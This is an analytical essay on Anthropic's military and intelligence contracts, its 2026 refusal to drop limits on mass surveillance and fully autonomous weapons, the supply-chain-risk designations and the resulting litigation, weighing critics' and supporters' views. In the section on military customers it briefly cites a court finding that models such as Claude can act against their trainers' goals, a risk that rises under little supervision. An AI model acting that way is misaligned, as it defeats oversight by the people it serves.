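# Anthropic's defense and intelligence work as a test of its safety identity

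## Anthropic, its safety premise and its military customers: the background

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. It makes Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and produce writing, analysis and code on request. With access to other software, Claude can also carry out tasks with little or no human direction. US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused a demand from the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to drop its last two limits on military use. The department then labelled Anthropic a risk to national security and stopped using its products.

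Anthropic had presented itself from the start as a developer that puts safety first. Some observers think the military sales disprove this, while others think the refusal proves it. Still others suspect that a reputation for safety was simply good business.

### The founding premise

Former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in January 2021 after disagreements at OpenAI over AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The founders included the siblings Dario Amodei, now chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, now president. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that directors must balance against shareholders' financial interests. This legal form allows the board to give up profit for that purpose but does not require it to do so in any given case, so outsiders can infer little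 from the charter alone about how the company will behave under pressure.

The founding claim is that a safety-focused company should work at the frontier, meaning with the most capable models of the day. The reasoning appears in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). AI systems might equal or exceed people at most intellectual work within a decade, the company argued, and nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably. It then gave several reasons why small models would not do for research on that problem:

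- The most serious dangers might arise only in systems near human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers against a written list of principles.
- Researchers need to learn how safety methods change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of the danger will probably have to come from large models.

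Anthropic conceded that building frontier models in order to study them may speed up the spread of the technology it fears. It called the choice a balancing act and cited its handling of the first Claude as an example of restraint. It trained the model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research before releasing it to the public in March 2023. By then, according to Anthropic, the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

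Being at the frontier therefore helps only if the company keeps its promise to hold back when safety requires it. But frontier models are expensive, so the company also has to keep customers and investors happy. The argument doesn't specify who those customers should be.

### Why military customers test the premise

One of the dangers in the 2023 document was that competitive races "could lead corporations or nations to deploy untrustworthy AI systems". Few customers fit that description better than an army that fears a rival's progress. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists among the undisputed facts that language models, including Claude, can produce responses that diverge from the goals of the people who trained them, and that the risk rises when a model acts with little supervision. Such a response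 might lead to a wrong refund in customer service, but to a death when the model is used to choose a target.

Anthropic also sees much less of what a military customer does. Its staff monitor ordinary users for violations and can suspend their accounts. For national security customers it built separate models, Claude Gov, with a monitoring tool that records risk scores, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the tool cannot intervene. The company cannot directly see how the department uses the model and has no technical means of enforcing its rules. It relies on the department to follow them, and the court described them as a purely contractual limit.

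The Department of Defense has more power over a supplier than a commercial client does. Both can take their business elsewhere, but the department can also shut a supplier out of other companies' defense contracts. In February 2026 it threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defense.

Anthropic's leaders do not necessarily regard defense work as a departure from the mission. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) stated his belief in "the existential importance of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies". If the worst outcome is that autocracies gain the strongest AI first, then arming democracies with it is arguably a safety measure. A defense contract can therefore be seen as betraying the safety premise or applying it, depending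 on which danger one prioritizes.

### Who supplied what

Claude mostly reached the military through other companies. Palantir makes software that armies, spy agencies and businesses use to combine and search large bodies of data. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing arm, rents out the servers and storage that such software runs on. In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir announced an arrangement in which Anthropic provided the models, Palantir put them inside its AI Platform, and Amazon Web Services supported the secure environment where Palantir ran the system. Their announcement described the work as processing complex data, spotting patterns, reviewing documents and helping officials make decisions in "time-sensitive situations". Claude also became part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's military software for combining intelligence and supporting targeting.

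Anthropic's direct relationship with the Defense Department began later, in July 2025, when the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave it a two-year agreement to develop prototypes. Anthropic said the department could spend up to $200 million under the agreement, though the department had not promised to spend that much. The main figures on the government side are Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who negotiated with Amodei by email.

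### The terms of the dispute

A classified network is a computer system on which a government handles secret information. It is separate from the public internet, and only people with a security clearance can access it. The US military grades cloud systems by "impact level". According to the article *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*, Palantir's environment was accredited at level 6, which covers information up to "secret", one step below top secret.

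Anthropic's public *Usage Policy*, the rules customers accept for using Claude, prohibits using it to design weapons, develop or operate targeting software, manage a battlefield or track people without their consent. An army could do little combat work under those terms. But the policy lets Anthropic write different terms for a government customer if it judges that the contract and safeguards adequately mitigate the harms. This clause was already in the *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on June 6, 2024. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes early exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis but kept the bans on weapons work and malicious cyber operations. By January 2026, the department's terms were considerably looser.

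The two limits are the restrictions that Anthropic would not give up.

- Mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei's example was the government's ability to buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and for the whole population.
- Fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. Amodei's objection here was mainly that current models are not reliable enough. He allowed that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defense.

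The department wanted to replace the limits with the contract term "any lawful use", also worded "all lawful purposes". A supplier that accepts it cannot forbid any use that the law allows. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that the term go into every contract through which the department buys AI services. The two sides could agree on the law and still disagree about the contract. For example, if the government may legally buy and analyze the purchased records, a contract for any lawful use permits Claude to do the analysis, but Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance would not.

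A supply chain risk designation is a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's public database of court cases, gives spying and sabotage as examples of such dangers. The designation lets the Department of War exclude the supplier from covered contracts. Amodei said the government had never before applied it to an American company.

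Anthropic received two designations under separate statutes. One rests on 10 U.S.C. 3252 (section 3252), and Anthropic challenged it in the federal district court in San Francisco. The other rests on 41 U.S.C. 4713 (section 4713). Hegseth made that determination on March 3, 2026, according to the court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Challenges to the section 4713 designation go to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so a win in one court leaves the other designation in place.

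The scope of the label was also disputed. Hegseth's public announcement barred defense contractors from any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) read the formal letter as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department.

### Chronology, June 2024 to November 2026

- June 2024: Anthropic announced exceptions to its usage policy that let selected US agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis.
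- November 7, 2024: Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that they would provide Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies.
- July 2025: The Department of Defense gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million, a month after the company had announced Claude Gov.
- Fall 2025: The department told Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with a term permitting all lawful uses.
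- February 27, 2026: A day after Amodei publicly refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk.
- March 9, 2026: Anthropic, which had received formal notice of its designation on March 4, filed challenges in San Francisco and Washington.
- March 26, 2026: Lin (2026), the judge in the San Francisco case, temporarily blocked the measures before her but left the department free to change suppliers.
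- April 8, 2026: The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case.
- August 27, 2026: Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic and that the section 3252 designation was illegal.
- September 25, 2026: The D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported.
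- Early October 2026: News reports confirmed that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in the Maven Smart System.
- November 20, 2026: Anthropic's petition of October 13 for a rehearing by the full D.C. Circuit was still pending when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it.

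### What each reading predicts

If revenue outweighs Anthropic's other priorities, its limits would likely give way when serious money depends on them, perhaps in stages and with a public-spirited explanation each time. The limits that last would likely be those no large customer wants to cross. Critics who see the company this way sometimes speak of safety-washing, or presenting a company as more committed to AI safety than its conduct warrants.

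If Anthropic acts on principle, it should keep its limits even when it expects to lose something by doing so. The most informative cases are those in which it expected a loss and refused anyway, because a rule that nobody wants to break is easy to keep. This reading does not require Anthropic to keep every rule, since a principled company may also decide that an old rule was too strict. That exception makes the reading hard to test. Its defenders need to explain which rules were principled, preferably without just picking the ones that Anthropic kept.

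The remaining possibility is that Anthropic's safety brand is commercially valuable. Some customers choose the company because they trust it, some researchers work there for the same reason, and investors pay for both. On this view, Anthropic keeps its limits when dropping them would cost more than keeping them. Publicly giving in on the surveillance of Americans might drive away staff and customers worth more than a defense contract, while quietly changing the terms of a classified deployment might cost nothing.

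This third prediction makes the first two hard to tell apart. A refusal that loses a contract looks like principle, but a company protecting its reputation for the sake of later sales would also refuse. That same company would make quiet concessions wherever it expected no one to notice, even though these look like greed for the current contract. Better evidence would come from cases where reputation and principle favor different choices, such as a limit that Anthropic held in private, or one that it held despite losing more money than its reputation could plausibly earn back. That loss should be judged by what Anthropic's leaders expected when they decided, because a refusal that later proved profitable may have looked ruinous at the time.

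## The view that Anthropic traded its safety premise for revenue

Critics made this charge within days of the Palantir announcement in November 2024. Futurism, a technology news site, began its report with "So much for putting safety first". Nabeel Qureshi, a frequent commentator on AI, asked readers on X to imagine telling Anthropic's founders in 2021 that they would be sending their model to the military front lines three years later.

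The news also divided the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two online communities that were discussing AI catastrophe long before most of the industry. Many members had thought of Anthropic as almost their own company. Prominent ones had urged engineers to work there, and wealthy sympathizers had invested. One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum concluded that Anthropic understood AI safety as preventing only unintended harm, not harm a customer intended. On LessWrong, an Anthropic researcher writing in a personal capacity replied that nobody could realistically shut the US government out of AI, and that people who worry about catastrophe should not also expect a company to prevent every misuse by the state. A regular critic of Anthropic agreed, arguing that hardly any of the catastrophic risk comes from military technology or intelligence analysis. Another commenter expected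 Anthropic to permit weapons development if it ever became highly profitable, and thought this wouldn't break a promise because a usage policy is not a commitment.

Much of this was a disagreement about what "safety" covers, which also runs through the later criticism. Critics tend to make three charges together: that Anthropic shares responsibility for what its military customers do (complicity), that military adoption speeds up the competition its founders wanted to make safer (racing), and that praise for two narrow refusals has extended to everything else it sells (safety-washing). Each charge depends on different facts, and any of them could be wrong even if the others are right.

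### Complicity

The refusal did not impress Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who has covered mass surveillance for decades. In Forever Wars' *America Doesn't Make Oppenheimers Like We Used To*, written on the day in February 2026 that Trump barred Anthropic from government work, Ackerman pointed out that Amodei had never offered to end the contract. Amodei had said he could not in good conscience accept the department's terms, but also that he strongly preferred to keep supplying the department. "Instead of quitting over principle, Amodei set Anthropic up to be fired," Ackerman wrote. Amodei had also assured the department, as a sign of good faith, that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations. Ackerman took this as close to a confession, since those operations reportedly included the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. He thought Amodei should have worried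 before signing the contract.

Futrelle (2026) made a similar case in *Garbage In, Carnage Out*, published in *The Nation*. Anthropic signed its contract in July 2025, when the administration's character was already obvious. In Futrelle's view, Claude's reported role in the bombing of Iran was therefore exactly what both sides had agreed to, not a breach of the contract.

Futrelle's more interesting argument is about the person who has to approve each attack. AI gives commanders a "moral buffer", because they can say they followed the machine's advice. Requiring human approval gives Anthropic a similar buffer, because the company can say that a person made the decision. Futrelle cited a 2024 investigation of an Israeli targeting system used in Gaza, in which one source described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a strike. If American officers check Claude's suggestions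 that hastily, the limit on fully autonomous weapons does more to ease Anthropic's conscience than to protect people on the ground. But the source was describing another army using a different system, so the account shows only that such hasty approval can happen.

The complicity charge holds only if Claude contributed materially to wrongful operations and Anthropic could have foreseen this and withheld the model. It is easy to accept that Anthropic could have done both. Anthropic cannot see how the department uses Claude, but it agreed to that arrangement in advance, so its ignorance is a poor excuse. It is much harder to establish from public reports how much Claude contributed to any particular strike.

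The best reply is that Anthropic bears some responsibility for its customer's unjust attacks, but that this doesn't refute its safety premise. A supplier that shares the blame for those attacks presumably also shares the credit for attacks its customer deters, and Anthropic never promised pacifism. Its founding argument was about powerful AI systems that nobody knows how to make reliable. In that sense of safety, an unlawful airstrike planned with Claude could be a terrible wrong without being the kind of failure Anthropic said it existed to prevent.

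In 2024, a LessWrong commenter tried to connect the two. They argued that if today's methods can make powerful models safe, it will be because training strongly shapes their behavior, so training them for lethal or adversarial work should make them more dangerous. This is a good argument, but it applies only if Anthropic trains models that way, and the 2024 announcement described data analysis and document review. Complicity is therefore more convincing as a moral charge against a defense contractor than as proof of a broken promise. It is also weak evidence of greed, since someone who sincerely wanted to arm democracies would have signed the same contract.

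### Racing

Military sales could bring in money, draw rivals into the same market, or give the government its own reasons to hurry, and any of these could contribute to the kind of race Anthropic warned about in 2023.

The money is the least convincing of these. Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth at most $200 million, less than 1 percent of the $30 billion the company raised from investors in February 2026. The government's haste is better documented. Brianna Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, quotes the department's AI strategy of January 2026, under which the department must treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Alignment here means getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend. The passage, written by Anthropic's own customer, is a clear example of the attitude the company had warned about.

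The charge that Anthropic helped create that attitude holds only if the military adopted frontier AI sooner, or less carefully, because Anthropic was willing to sell it. Amodei has said that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks. One LessWrong commenter thought that without willing AI companies, slow procurement and exclusive deals with older contractors might have delayed military AI by two years or more. Another expected the government to build its own models instead, using the National Security Agency's computers.

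Rivals were not far behind. Meta had opened its Llama models to defense users by November 2024, and OpenAI was seeking closer ties with the department. In February 2026, OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Anthropic may well have brought adoption forward by some months, but probably not by years.

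Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that AI companies created the race themselves by stalling regulation when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. All of them "succumb to the incentives", he said, but Anthropic was perhaps the most striking case because it had talked so much about safety. His immediate evidence was a change to Anthropic's rules for developing its own models, which is more informative about racing than the defense sales are.

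### The February 2026 revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. It required stricter safeguards once a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons. If Anthropic could not provide those safeguards in time, it would pause. The company called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

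Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026. Sophie Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organization GovAI, set out what had changed:

- Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. The new text promises delay only for as long as the company believes it has a significant lead.
- Several demanding safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry. They include security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model.
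- Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons and committed to maintaining them whatever its competitors do.
- It promised a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a public roadmap of safety goals, which are not binding.

Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that Washington had turned away from safety rules and toward competitiveness, and that no company could meet the highest safeguards alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* more bluntly that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, 2026).

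Critics link this change to the Pentagon dispute partly because of its timing. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* noted that the company made the change on the same day that news broke of Hegseth's ultimatum. But a CNN report carried by CP24 found no clear link between the two. There is also reason to doubt one, because Hegseth wanted Anthropic to change what the military could do with Claude, while the scaling policy governs when Anthropic may build and release models, so the revision gave him nothing he had asked for. Some influence remains possible, since the department had been pressing Anthropic since the fall, but the shared date is weak evidence for it.

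PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, credited Anthropic in *The Anthropic saga exposes AI's regulatory black hole* with keeping the two limits but called them the bare minimum. It argued that the pledge Anthropic abandoned was the one that might have slowed the race. In *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, the Center for AI Safety saw a continuing trend of AI companies weakening their commitments as profit incentives grow. Anthropic had done something similar before. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third, but in May 2025 it released a model under the third level without having publicly defined the fourth.

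Others were less accusing. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behavior, said in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* that Anthropic evidently believed it had to go into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models' capabilities.

Williams and Freund, who at first disliked the revision, offer the best defense of it. They point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. They had never thought a pause likely, so they prefer an honest change to a promise Anthropic would not keep. But they fault the company for letting people believe the promise was binding. They also argue, much as Tegmark does, that if competition keeps any company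 from slowing down alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation that would slow everyone.

The revision is good evidence that Anthropic will give up a safety commitment when keeping it might mean losing its place at the frontier. It is less clear whether revenue was the motive. Anthropic had argued since its founding that safety research requires frontier models, so someone who sincerely believed this could have made the same decision. But this reasoning permits a great deal, because a competitor will nearly always be pushing ahead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, less than five months after version 3.0. A company that can rewrite its rules this easily is bound by them mainly through its reputation.

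Anthropic did not apply the same reasoning to the Pentagon. It refused even though a rival was ready to replace it there too. One explanation is that a pause could have endangered the whole business, while the Pentagon contract was small. But Hegseth had also threatened to blacklist the company, and nobody could predict what that would cost.

### Safety-washing

A few days after the refusal, Gizmodo's *The Pentagon's Claude Use in Iran* observed that Anthropic had objected to hypothetical future uses but to nothing the military was already doing. The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey, writing with a former OpenAI team lead in *Testing the Limits* (2026), argued that the companies' red lines set a "remarkably low bar" and, by concentrating on weapons with no human involvement, draw attention away from the software that already helps people choose and confirm targets. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist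 at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks the discussion of red lines obscures the more basic problem that generative AI is too inaccurate for targeting.

As Rosen noted, the limits in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements also don't prohibit mass surveillance of foreigners. Some people on LessWrong defended the distinction between citizens and foreigners, arguing that a government has far more power over its own citizens. Others replied that governments also exercise power over foreigners, through wars and drone strikes.

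Some critics suspect that Anthropic wanted the fight. In The American Conservative's *The Big Problem with Anthropic's 'AI Safety' Brand*, Jack Poulson, a journalist who quit Google over a censored search engine for China, said the feud might be a marketing strategy aimed at liberals in Silicon Valley. He pointed to a 2023 workshop that Anthropic representatives attended with senior CIA officials, and the magazine added that the company had hired a longtime Palantir employee to run its government sales. This shows that Anthropic was eager for intelligence customers, but not that it welcomed a public break with one.

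The safety-washing charge holds only if the two limits barely restricted the military and the public judged the whole company by its refusal. If the washing was deliberate, Anthropic must also have encouraged that mistake. There was plenty of praise. Futrelle quotes Garry Kasparov, the former chess champion, calling Amodei "a man of courage".

The charge of deliberate deception is harder to support. In the statement announcing his refusal, Amodei also listed operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's military uses and endorsed partially autonomous weapons. Futrelle and Ackerman built much of their case from that statement, which suggests Anthropic wasn't covering these things up. This doesn't refute Dorsey's version of the charge, since public attention can settle on the wrong thing without anyone lying.

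Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) describes the department's rejection of Anthropic's limits as a clear sign that it was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards on weapons. An organization with no stake in Anthropic's brand evidently thought the limits were worth having. But the department may have been fighting over who gets to decide, without planning to do either of the things the limits prohibited.

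The blogger Anil Dash (2026), in *A Cookie for Dario?*, was glad that Amodei had refused but saw little to celebrate in a company declining to enable war crimes. He also thought refusing was an easy commercial decision, because serving the Pentagon directly would mean endless paperwork, features that almost no ordinary customer wants and the risk of antagonizing expensive employees. His account is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic sold its principles for defense revenue, which an editor's note in Forever Wars described as one of the few stable sources of income for AI companies. Dash could answer that Amazon and Palantir had been handling most of the tedious work, so the business was attractive until the Pentagon wanted more. But if direct work was as unappealing as he says, the critics still have to explain why Anthropic took on a direct agreement with the department in 2025.

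## The view that defense work and its limits both follow from the safety premise

Anthropic's own answer is that its mission required the work. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, gave the fullest version of the reasoning in January 2026, a month before the break with the department. He was writing about what he calls powerful AI, which would amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". His argument runs roughly as follows:

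1. A country whose military had powerful AI could overwhelm any country without it.
2. Powerful AI would also remove an old check on tyranny. Dictators today need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse.
3. Only comparably powerful AI can defend against these dangers.
4. Democratic governments are the safest holders of such AI, because their laws and institutions normally stop armies and spy agencies from turning on the public.
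5. Those safeguards could still fail, since AI tools need so few people to operate them.

Amodei concludes that democracies should have AI for their defense, but "carefully and within limits". He compares democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but sometimes attacks it. His rule would permit any use of AI for defense unless it made a democracy more like the autocracies it opposes.

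On this view, Anthropic sells to the military and refuses some of the military's requests out of the same concern for safety. Refusing all defense work would leave democracies open to conquest, but supplying them without limits could help one of them become the kind of state it was arming itself against.

### The premise that carries the weight

Amodei works hardest to defend the claim that only AI can counter AI. Nuclear weapons might not deter an attacker whose AI could find submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. A country might also fall to surveillance and propaganda without any clear moment for a nuclear response. Drones and cyberdefenses would help only if equally capable AI powered them. Because each generation of AI can help build the next, an early leader might become very hard to catch up with. He admits that some of this may be infeasible, but thinks the stakes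 are too high to count on that.

Tegmark's *The AGI Entente Delusion* argues that the whole strategy, which Amodei calls an "entente" of democracies, is bad for American security regardless of one's views on ethics or geopolitics. One worry is that a race for powerful AI leaves less time to make it safe, in which case winning may not help. Amodei concedes this tension and proposes denying China advanced chips, which would give democracies a few years' lead that they could use to proceed more carefully. He calls this perhaps the most important single action available. Someone could therefore accept his whole account of the danger and still doubt that selling Claude to the Pentagon does much to reduce it.

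The argument depends most on the claim that democratic governments can be trusted with this technology more than anyone else. Without it, the other premises would support keeping powerful AI away from every army. The claim also has to be true of the actual customer, whoever is in office, and not only of democracies in general.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic believes the argument. Amodei says the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If that figure is right, Anthropic lost more by refusing those customers than it could have earned from its direct agreement with the department, though the decision presumably also helped its standing in Washington.

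### How well the two limits fit

The limit on mass surveillance follows from the argument. In his January essay, Amodei treats domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as "bright red lines". He writes that the government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution. Sorting through the recordings used to be impractical, but AI could turn them into a picture of most citizens' loyalties.

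Fully autonomous weapons are harder to fit into this view. Amodei thinks democracies may one day need them, and his main fear in the essay was that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. But Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* defended the weapons limit only on the ground that current models are too unreliable. Amodei had even offered to help the department improve them.

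This is an ordinary judgment about product safety. It fits Anthropic's founding concern with untrustworthy systems, but it will no longer apply if the models become reliable enough. The fear that a few people could command an army, however, grows as the models improve.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei later tied the weapons limit more closely to his main argument. He proposed banning fully autonomous weapons at home, including in police work, while accepting that democracies may need them against foreign enemies. He wanted courts, legislatures and senior human commanders to oversee those weapons, perhaps with a judge or legal panel able to switch them off.

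### What the outside supporters defended

Anthropic's supporters were not all defending the same thing. Many who never made this argument backed the company in amicus briefs, which let outsiders advise a court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket for the D.C. Circuit case lists 15 such briefs for Anthropic on April 22, 2026, and one for the government the next day, from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute.

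Some employees of OpenAI and Google defended the limits themselves. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic over basic human rights safeguards*, reported that more than 30 of them, including Google DeepMind's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief within hours of Anthropic's lawsuit. They warned that punishing a leading AI company would damage American competitiveness. Briseño (2026), in *OpenAI, Google Workers Back Anthropic In DOD Usage Feud*, reported that in June employees of the two companies told the San Francisco court about the risks of lethal weapons without human oversight. Fortune (2026) reported that nearly 900 employees had already signed an open letter urging their own leaders to refuse domestic mass surveillance and autonomous lethal targeting.

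In *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War*, Irpan (2026), a signatory of the March brief, wrote that Americans' privacy now depends partly on inefficiency, because compiling everything the government holds on one person takes so much work. AI could remove that protection. Irpan would also prefer that fully autonomous weapons not exist. Yet he thought the department had every right to drop the contract, and objected only to what it did next.

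Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026), a group of 14 scholars, said they were not partial to Anthropic and that many of them had different views about where AI development should go. They opposed mass surveillance, arguing that it violates human dignity and gives a remote authority the oversight that Catholic teaching would leave to local communities. They were stricter than Anthropic on weapons. They read just-war doctrine as requiring a person to judge whether an attack is proportionate and spares noncombatants, so they would reject autonomous weapons even if the technology were perfectly reliable.

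The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology supported the surveillance limit but did not address weapons. In their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), they explained why a promise of lawful use reassured them so little. By January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years, and its analysts needed only internal approval to search it. X-Mode, another supplier to the military, had gathered locations through apps, including popular Muslim prayer and dating apps. The ACLU praised Anthropic's advocacy but wanted Congress to settle the matter by banning agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain.

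For other supporters, the punishment mattered more than the limits. In *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), the free speech group FIRE and its allies, including the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that Anthropic's decisions about what Claude will and won't do are a form of expression, and that the government had retaliated against the company for its views. Their argument doesn't depend on whether Anthropic's limits are wise.

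Business groups worried about government contracting. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four technology associations complained that the department had turned a contract dispute into a security finding and skipped the steps Congress required. Many of their members had money at stake because they sell to the government and use Claude to build what they sell. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) also focused on procedure, while acknowledging that the department's power over supply chain risks "deserves serious respect".

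The retired officers and former officials argued partly from the military's own interests. Newsday reported that 22 former senior military officials, including former secretaries of the Air Force, Army and Navy, backed Anthropic in March. In April, former service secretaries told the appeals court that it was dangerous for civilian leaders to use the risk label for reasons other than national security, according to MLex's *Former US military secretaries say designating Anthropic risk weakens military* (2026). Former senior national security officials filed a separate brief. Gizmodo reported that Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, also signed a public letter describing the designations as a defense against infiltration by foreign adversaries, not a tool against American companies.

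None of these arguments depends on Amodei's belief that AI companies should arm democracies. Someone who wanted Anthropic out of defense work could have agreed with most of them. The briefs are good evidence that the government's response alarmed people with very different politics. They are weaker evidence that Anthropic drew its limits in the right places, and almost no evidence that it was right to sell Claude to the military.

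### A democracy the company distrusts

Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, accused Amodei of dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while handing AI to "the world's most lethal military machine". The magazine noted that the president commanding that military had just invaded one country and was trying to starve another into submission.

Amodei's words lend the objection some support. In January he wrote that safeguards against abuse were "already gradually eroding in some democracies", without naming any. He ranked democracies with advanced AI second, after the Chinese Communist Party, among the actors he worried about. He was blunter during the dispute, when he accused OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of "dictator-style praise to Trump", according to Fortune. On March 5, Amodei apologized for the tone of a leaked post to Anthropic's staff and said it did not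 reflect his considered views.

Part of his reply is already in the argument, which includes limits because even a democracy might abuse AI. He also wants new laws to constrain the government, and says in a footnote to the January essay that Anthropic tries to be an honest broker rather than back or oppose any party. The comparison that matters most to him is with China, and the United States could be a badly flawed democracy and still be much the safer of the two.

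This is a reasonable answer about abuses at home if the limits hold. But Anthropic could not enforce them itself, so it was relying on the good faith of a customer it had reason to doubt.

The answer is less convincing about aggression abroad. Amodei gives high priority to defending Ukraine and Taiwan, but he also endorses using intelligence services to weaken autocracies from within. His rule distinguishes between ways of using AI, not between just and unjust wars, so it would not clearly have kept Claude out of the operation in Venezuela or the bombing of Iran. Amodei accepts this because he thinks operational decisions belong to the military, not a private company. The case for supplying the military therefore depends heavily on the judgment of whoever commands it.

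Amodei did not abandon the premise when the government tried to punish Anthropic. He wrote on March 5 that the company had "much more in common" with the department than differences, and offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the transition. That offer is hard to explain as a pursuit of immediate revenue. It would also be odd to make it to a government that might be turning against its own people, unless Amodei thought foreign autocracies were a much greater danger.

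### Protection for Americans only

Four human rights organizations filed a brief in San Francisco that supported neither side. In the Abolitionist Law Center's *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026), they objected that Anthropic's limits would allow mass surveillance of non-citizens in the United States and mass civilian deaths abroad. Like Futrelle, they argued that human approval can become a rubber stamp, because AI makes it possible to identify, track and kill a target in seconds.

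The limit on fully autonomous weapons does offer foreigners some protection, since they would be the most likely targets. The surveillance limit does not cover them, as Rosen noted, and Amodei expressly supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

One defense of the difference, in the Washington Examiner's *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon*, is that a country uses weapons against its enemies but domestic surveillance against its own people. Amodei's argument is that a government that can identify every critic at home can crush its opposition and cease to be a democracy. Watching a foreign population carries less of that danger and may help deter a hostile state.

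But Anthropic also told Hegseth that mass surveillance of Americans violates fundamental rights. If foreigners have the same rights, that argument can't easily justify a limit that protects only Americans, though the goal of protecting American democracy can. Amodei's January essay comes close to saying that foreigners do have them by proposing that large-scale surveillance with powerful AI should, in some cases, count as a crime against humanity.

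Foreign and domestic data are also hard to separate. ACLU and CDT pointed out that the National Security Agency's collection abroad picks up vast quantities of Americans' communications. According to news reports from 2013, the agency was gathering nearly 5 billion records a day on the locations of cell phones, some of them American. Someone would have to identify the Americans' data before a limit could protect it.

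Who counts as an American also matters. In one brief, the ACLU and CDT defined "Americans" as everyone in the United States and "U.S. persons" abroad. That definition would cover the non-citizens in the country whom the human rights groups worried about, but it did not bind the department.

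## The view that a supplier should not limit lawful military use

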